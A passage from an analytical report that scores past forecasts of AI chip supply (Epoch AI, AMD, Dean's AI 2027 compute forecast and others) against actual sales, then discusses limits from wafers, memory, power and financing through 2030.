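| August 2024 | Epoch AI | Growth in GPU production to 2030 | 30–100% a year | Packaging capacity grew about 87% during 2025 |
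| December 2024 | Omdia | Nvidia's share of server spending | Close to its peak at 43% | Probably about right |

AMD made its two forecasts for 2027 six months apart. Lisa Su's December forecast implied that the market would grow about 70% a year, from $45 billion in 2023 to $77 billion in 2024 and $130 billion in 2025. Nvidia's computing revenue alone was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, $111.0 billion in the next three quarters, an annual rate of $148 billion.

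Reaching $400 billion in 2027 looks achievable. It would take growth of about 60% a year from 2025, or less if custom chips are included. In September 2026 Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for one quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Its AI chip revenue for all of fiscal 2024 was $12.2 billion.

Aaron Rakers, an analyst at Wells Fargo, built his model because the usual market research firms had no good count of data-centre GPUs. It covers every GPU sold into data centres from 2015 to 2022, including cheap cards for video and graphics, and extrapolates to 2027. Rakers assumed that demand would exceed supply throughout. The Next Platform extended the trend and concluded that annual sales would probably pass $100 billion in 2028. They passed it in 2024, four years earlier. Nvidia's fiscal 2025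 revenue and AMD's GPU sales add up to about $102 billion, even after a 5% deduction for software and cloud services.

The Next Platform also guessed that GPUs with CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory would rise from a quarter of Nvidia's shipments in 2022 to a third in 2027. Dividing Epoch's counts by TechInsights' counts gives 29% for 2022 and 34% for 2023. If both sets of counts are right, these GPUs had already reached the share forecast for 2027 by 2023.

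Omdia's remark is harder to score. In December 2024, Omdia analyst Vlad Galabov said of Nvidia's 43% share of server spending, "We're close to the peak", according to the NZ Herald. Nvidia's $148 billion of computing revenue in 2025 would have been 43% of server spending if that spending had grown by half, to $344 billion. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies grew about 70% that year, so a flat or falling share is quite plausible. Nvidia's share of the computing power sold was about 65% in both 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. As a forecast of Nvidia's sales, though, the remark would have been badly wrong, because the computing power Nvidia sold grew 2.7-fold in 2025.

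### Epoch's study of scaling to 2030

In an August 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the world could support by 2030. For chips, it started from suppliers' plans. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year. Epoch reduced this to about 35% growth in volume because TSMC was also raising prices. It made the same adjustment to AMD's forecast of 70% growth, reducing it to about 60%. CoWoS capacity had recently grown by 30% to 100% a year, and Epoch used that range for growth in GPU production.

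It then estimated how much of the supply one developer could use:

- One company would own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre GPUs.
- It would devote about 80% of its chips to training.
- A run would last two to nine months.

The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Given the ownership and training shares above, using 100 million chips in one run would require a world stock of roughly 310 million to 1.25 billion.

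So far, supply has grown near the top of Epoch's range. The study's starting point, a forecast of 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, was too low. The study also cited TSMC's plan to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, which would have meant about 54,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* now gives an estimate of 65,000 to 75,000 for that date.

A training run that kept up with the trend in training compute, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, would need about 20 million H100-equivalents, far fewer than the median of 100 million. Epoch estimated that the world would need about 100 million in total for one developer to get 20 million. If annual sales only double each year from their 2025 level, the world total passes 100 million around the end of 2027 and reaches about 430 million at the start of 2030. A single run could then use the median of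 100 million chips, but only if its developer had nearly 30% of the world's supply.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, came with a separate forecast of chip supply, *Compute Forecast*. In it, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The rate combines 1.35-fold growth from better chips with 1.65-fold from making more of them.

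| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, Dean | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Sales, from Epoch's data | 5.1 million | 13.7 million | About 11 million by mid-year | |
| Year-end stock, Dean | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Stock, from Epoch's data | 6.7 million | 20 million | About 32 million at mid-year | |
| AI data-centre spending, Dean | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
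| AI data-centre power, Dean | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

(The 2024 values are estimates of the past. Epoch's stock is lower that year partly because its data begin in 2022.)

Sales in 2025 were about 25% above Dean's forecast, and the stock should pass 40 million before the end of 2026 unless sales collapse. The forecast that 25 million would be produced in 2026 is still in doubt, because to meet it chipmakers would have to sell about 14 million H100-equivalents in the second half of the year.

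Dean's forecast for 2025 was too low because it assumed that newer chips, being harder to make, would slow growth. Dean expected packaging and memory production to double each year, but reduced forecast growth to 1.65-fold to account for this difficulty. Without the reduction, the forecast would have been 2.7-fold, which matches actual growth.

The forecast was much less accurate on power. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that AI data centres had reached 29.6 GW by late 2025, about twice the 15 GW Dean forecast. The chips accounted for only 11.8 GW. Epoch's rule that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips would give a total of about 24 GW, still far above Dean's figure. Dean evidently allowed too little power for each H100-equivalent, at about 750 watts including cooling and other equipment.

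### Why the errors mostly ran in one direction

Factory expansion explains most of the growth that forecasters missed. If CoWoS capacity rose steadily between Epoch's year-end figures, TSMC could process 2.7 times as many wafers in 2024 as in 2023. The total computing power Nvidia sold tripled in 2024, and most of the chips it sold in both years were Hoppers. In 2025 packaging capacity roughly doubled again, while computing power per wafer rose about 30% as Nvidia moved to Blackwell and Google to faster TPUs. Faster chips may explain more of the 2025 growth than these figures imply, because Epoch has also published a higher estimate of 2024 packaging capacity, which would make the 2025 expansion smaller.

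Demand was the underlying cause, because TSMC kept ordering more equipment as its customers asked for more chips. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the boom began. A forecast that accurately reflected every supplier's plans could still be far too low.

One surge in demand caused nearly all of these misses, so they are not independent evidence that chip forecasts are always too low. Intel's forecast was too high because it depended on demand for one unpopular product.

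Since then, spending has exceeded Dean's forecast by much more than supply has. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, a level Dean had forecast for 2027. Some of the money pays for buildings and for chips that will arrive later, but chips also appear to be scarce, since hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

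### Wafers and memory

The strongest reason to expect slower growth is that chip designers can no longer expand mainly by taking factory capacity from others. Epoch AI, in its 2024 study, and Dean both thought processor wafers were unlikely to be the main limit. That was true in 2025, when the four largest American designers used only about 12% of advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI. But that figure combines TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, and the shortage is in 3-nanometre wafers.

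Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That increase alone would let AI chip production grow by over 40%. After that, AI chips can take little more capacity from phones and PCs, so growth depends on new factories. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years.

Chipmakers could still shift some wafers from phones to AI in 2026. Shifting a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers used for phones would produce about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7s, equivalent to roughly 3.5 million H100s. That would help, but it is less than chipmakers sold in the last quarter of 2025.

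Those extra chips would also need high-bandwidth memory, which is still scarce. If sales of consumer devices fell 25%, the wafers freed from making ordinary memory would supply only about a quarter of 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory. The freed ordinary memory would equal nearly 80% of that demand in bits, but high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. Manufacturers also have less reason to switch because ordinary memory has become so profitable.

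The industry has worked around shortages before. Amkor packaged H200s for China, and Amazon and Google are starting to use Intel's packaging. TSMC planned record capital spending for 2026. These changes should help, though extra packaging does little when processors and memory are scarce.

### Power

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI identified power as the constraint most likely to bind first. It estimated that American AI data centres could grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW by 2030. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing capacity, as Epoch AI estimates from customs records, its share of the chips sold by late 2025 needed about 17 to 21 GW, more than half of the 2030 figure after only two years. Not all of those chips were running, but the industry evidently found power faster than utilities' forecasts implied.

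Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that each dollar spent on chips has added a roughly constant amount of power demand, because computation per watt and per dollar have improved at similar rates. A 70% rise in chip spending therefore requires about 70% more new power capacity each year.

### Money

Finance is a more basic limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To spend more than that, they would have to borrow, find new investors or use their savings. Spending of $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it grew 70% a year from that level in 2026, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's output.

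The best reply to this argument is revenue growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so at least one large user of chips could soon afford many more. Outside investors are also willing to pay. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. They closed the first $35 billion, for 1 GW, in June. At that price, 20 GW would cost $700 billion, so most of the money is still to come.

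### How fast could supply keep growing?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can continue to the end of the decade, though a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation or shortages of chips and energy could break them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which draws on the AI Futures Project's work, expects yearly growth to fall from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031. It cites the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, as a reason. It still projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW in 2031.

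In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt look at skilled labour instead and conclude that it will probably keep cumulative computing capacity below 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034. That limit would hardly matter in practice, since 300 million H100s running at their peak 16-bit rate for ten years would perform only about a ten-thousandth as many operations.

Some new forecasts may be too high because they apply the growth rate of computing power to the number of chips. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (2026), Satariano, Mozur and colleagues start from 20 million chips, double the number every nine months and get about 200 million by the end of 2028. But Epoch's nine-month doubling describes the computing power sold each quarter. The number of chips grows more slowly because each new generation is faster.

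Growth seems likely to slow from 2.5-fold before 2030, because neither spending nor AI's share of wafers can keep rising at recent rates. The slowdown could be gradual, because computing power per dollar is also improving. Epoch AI estimates that it has improved by 49% a year since 2023, although the longer trend is closer to 30%. If spending on chips stopped growing and the factories could make enough of the newer designs, sales of computing power would still grow by 30% to 50% a year.
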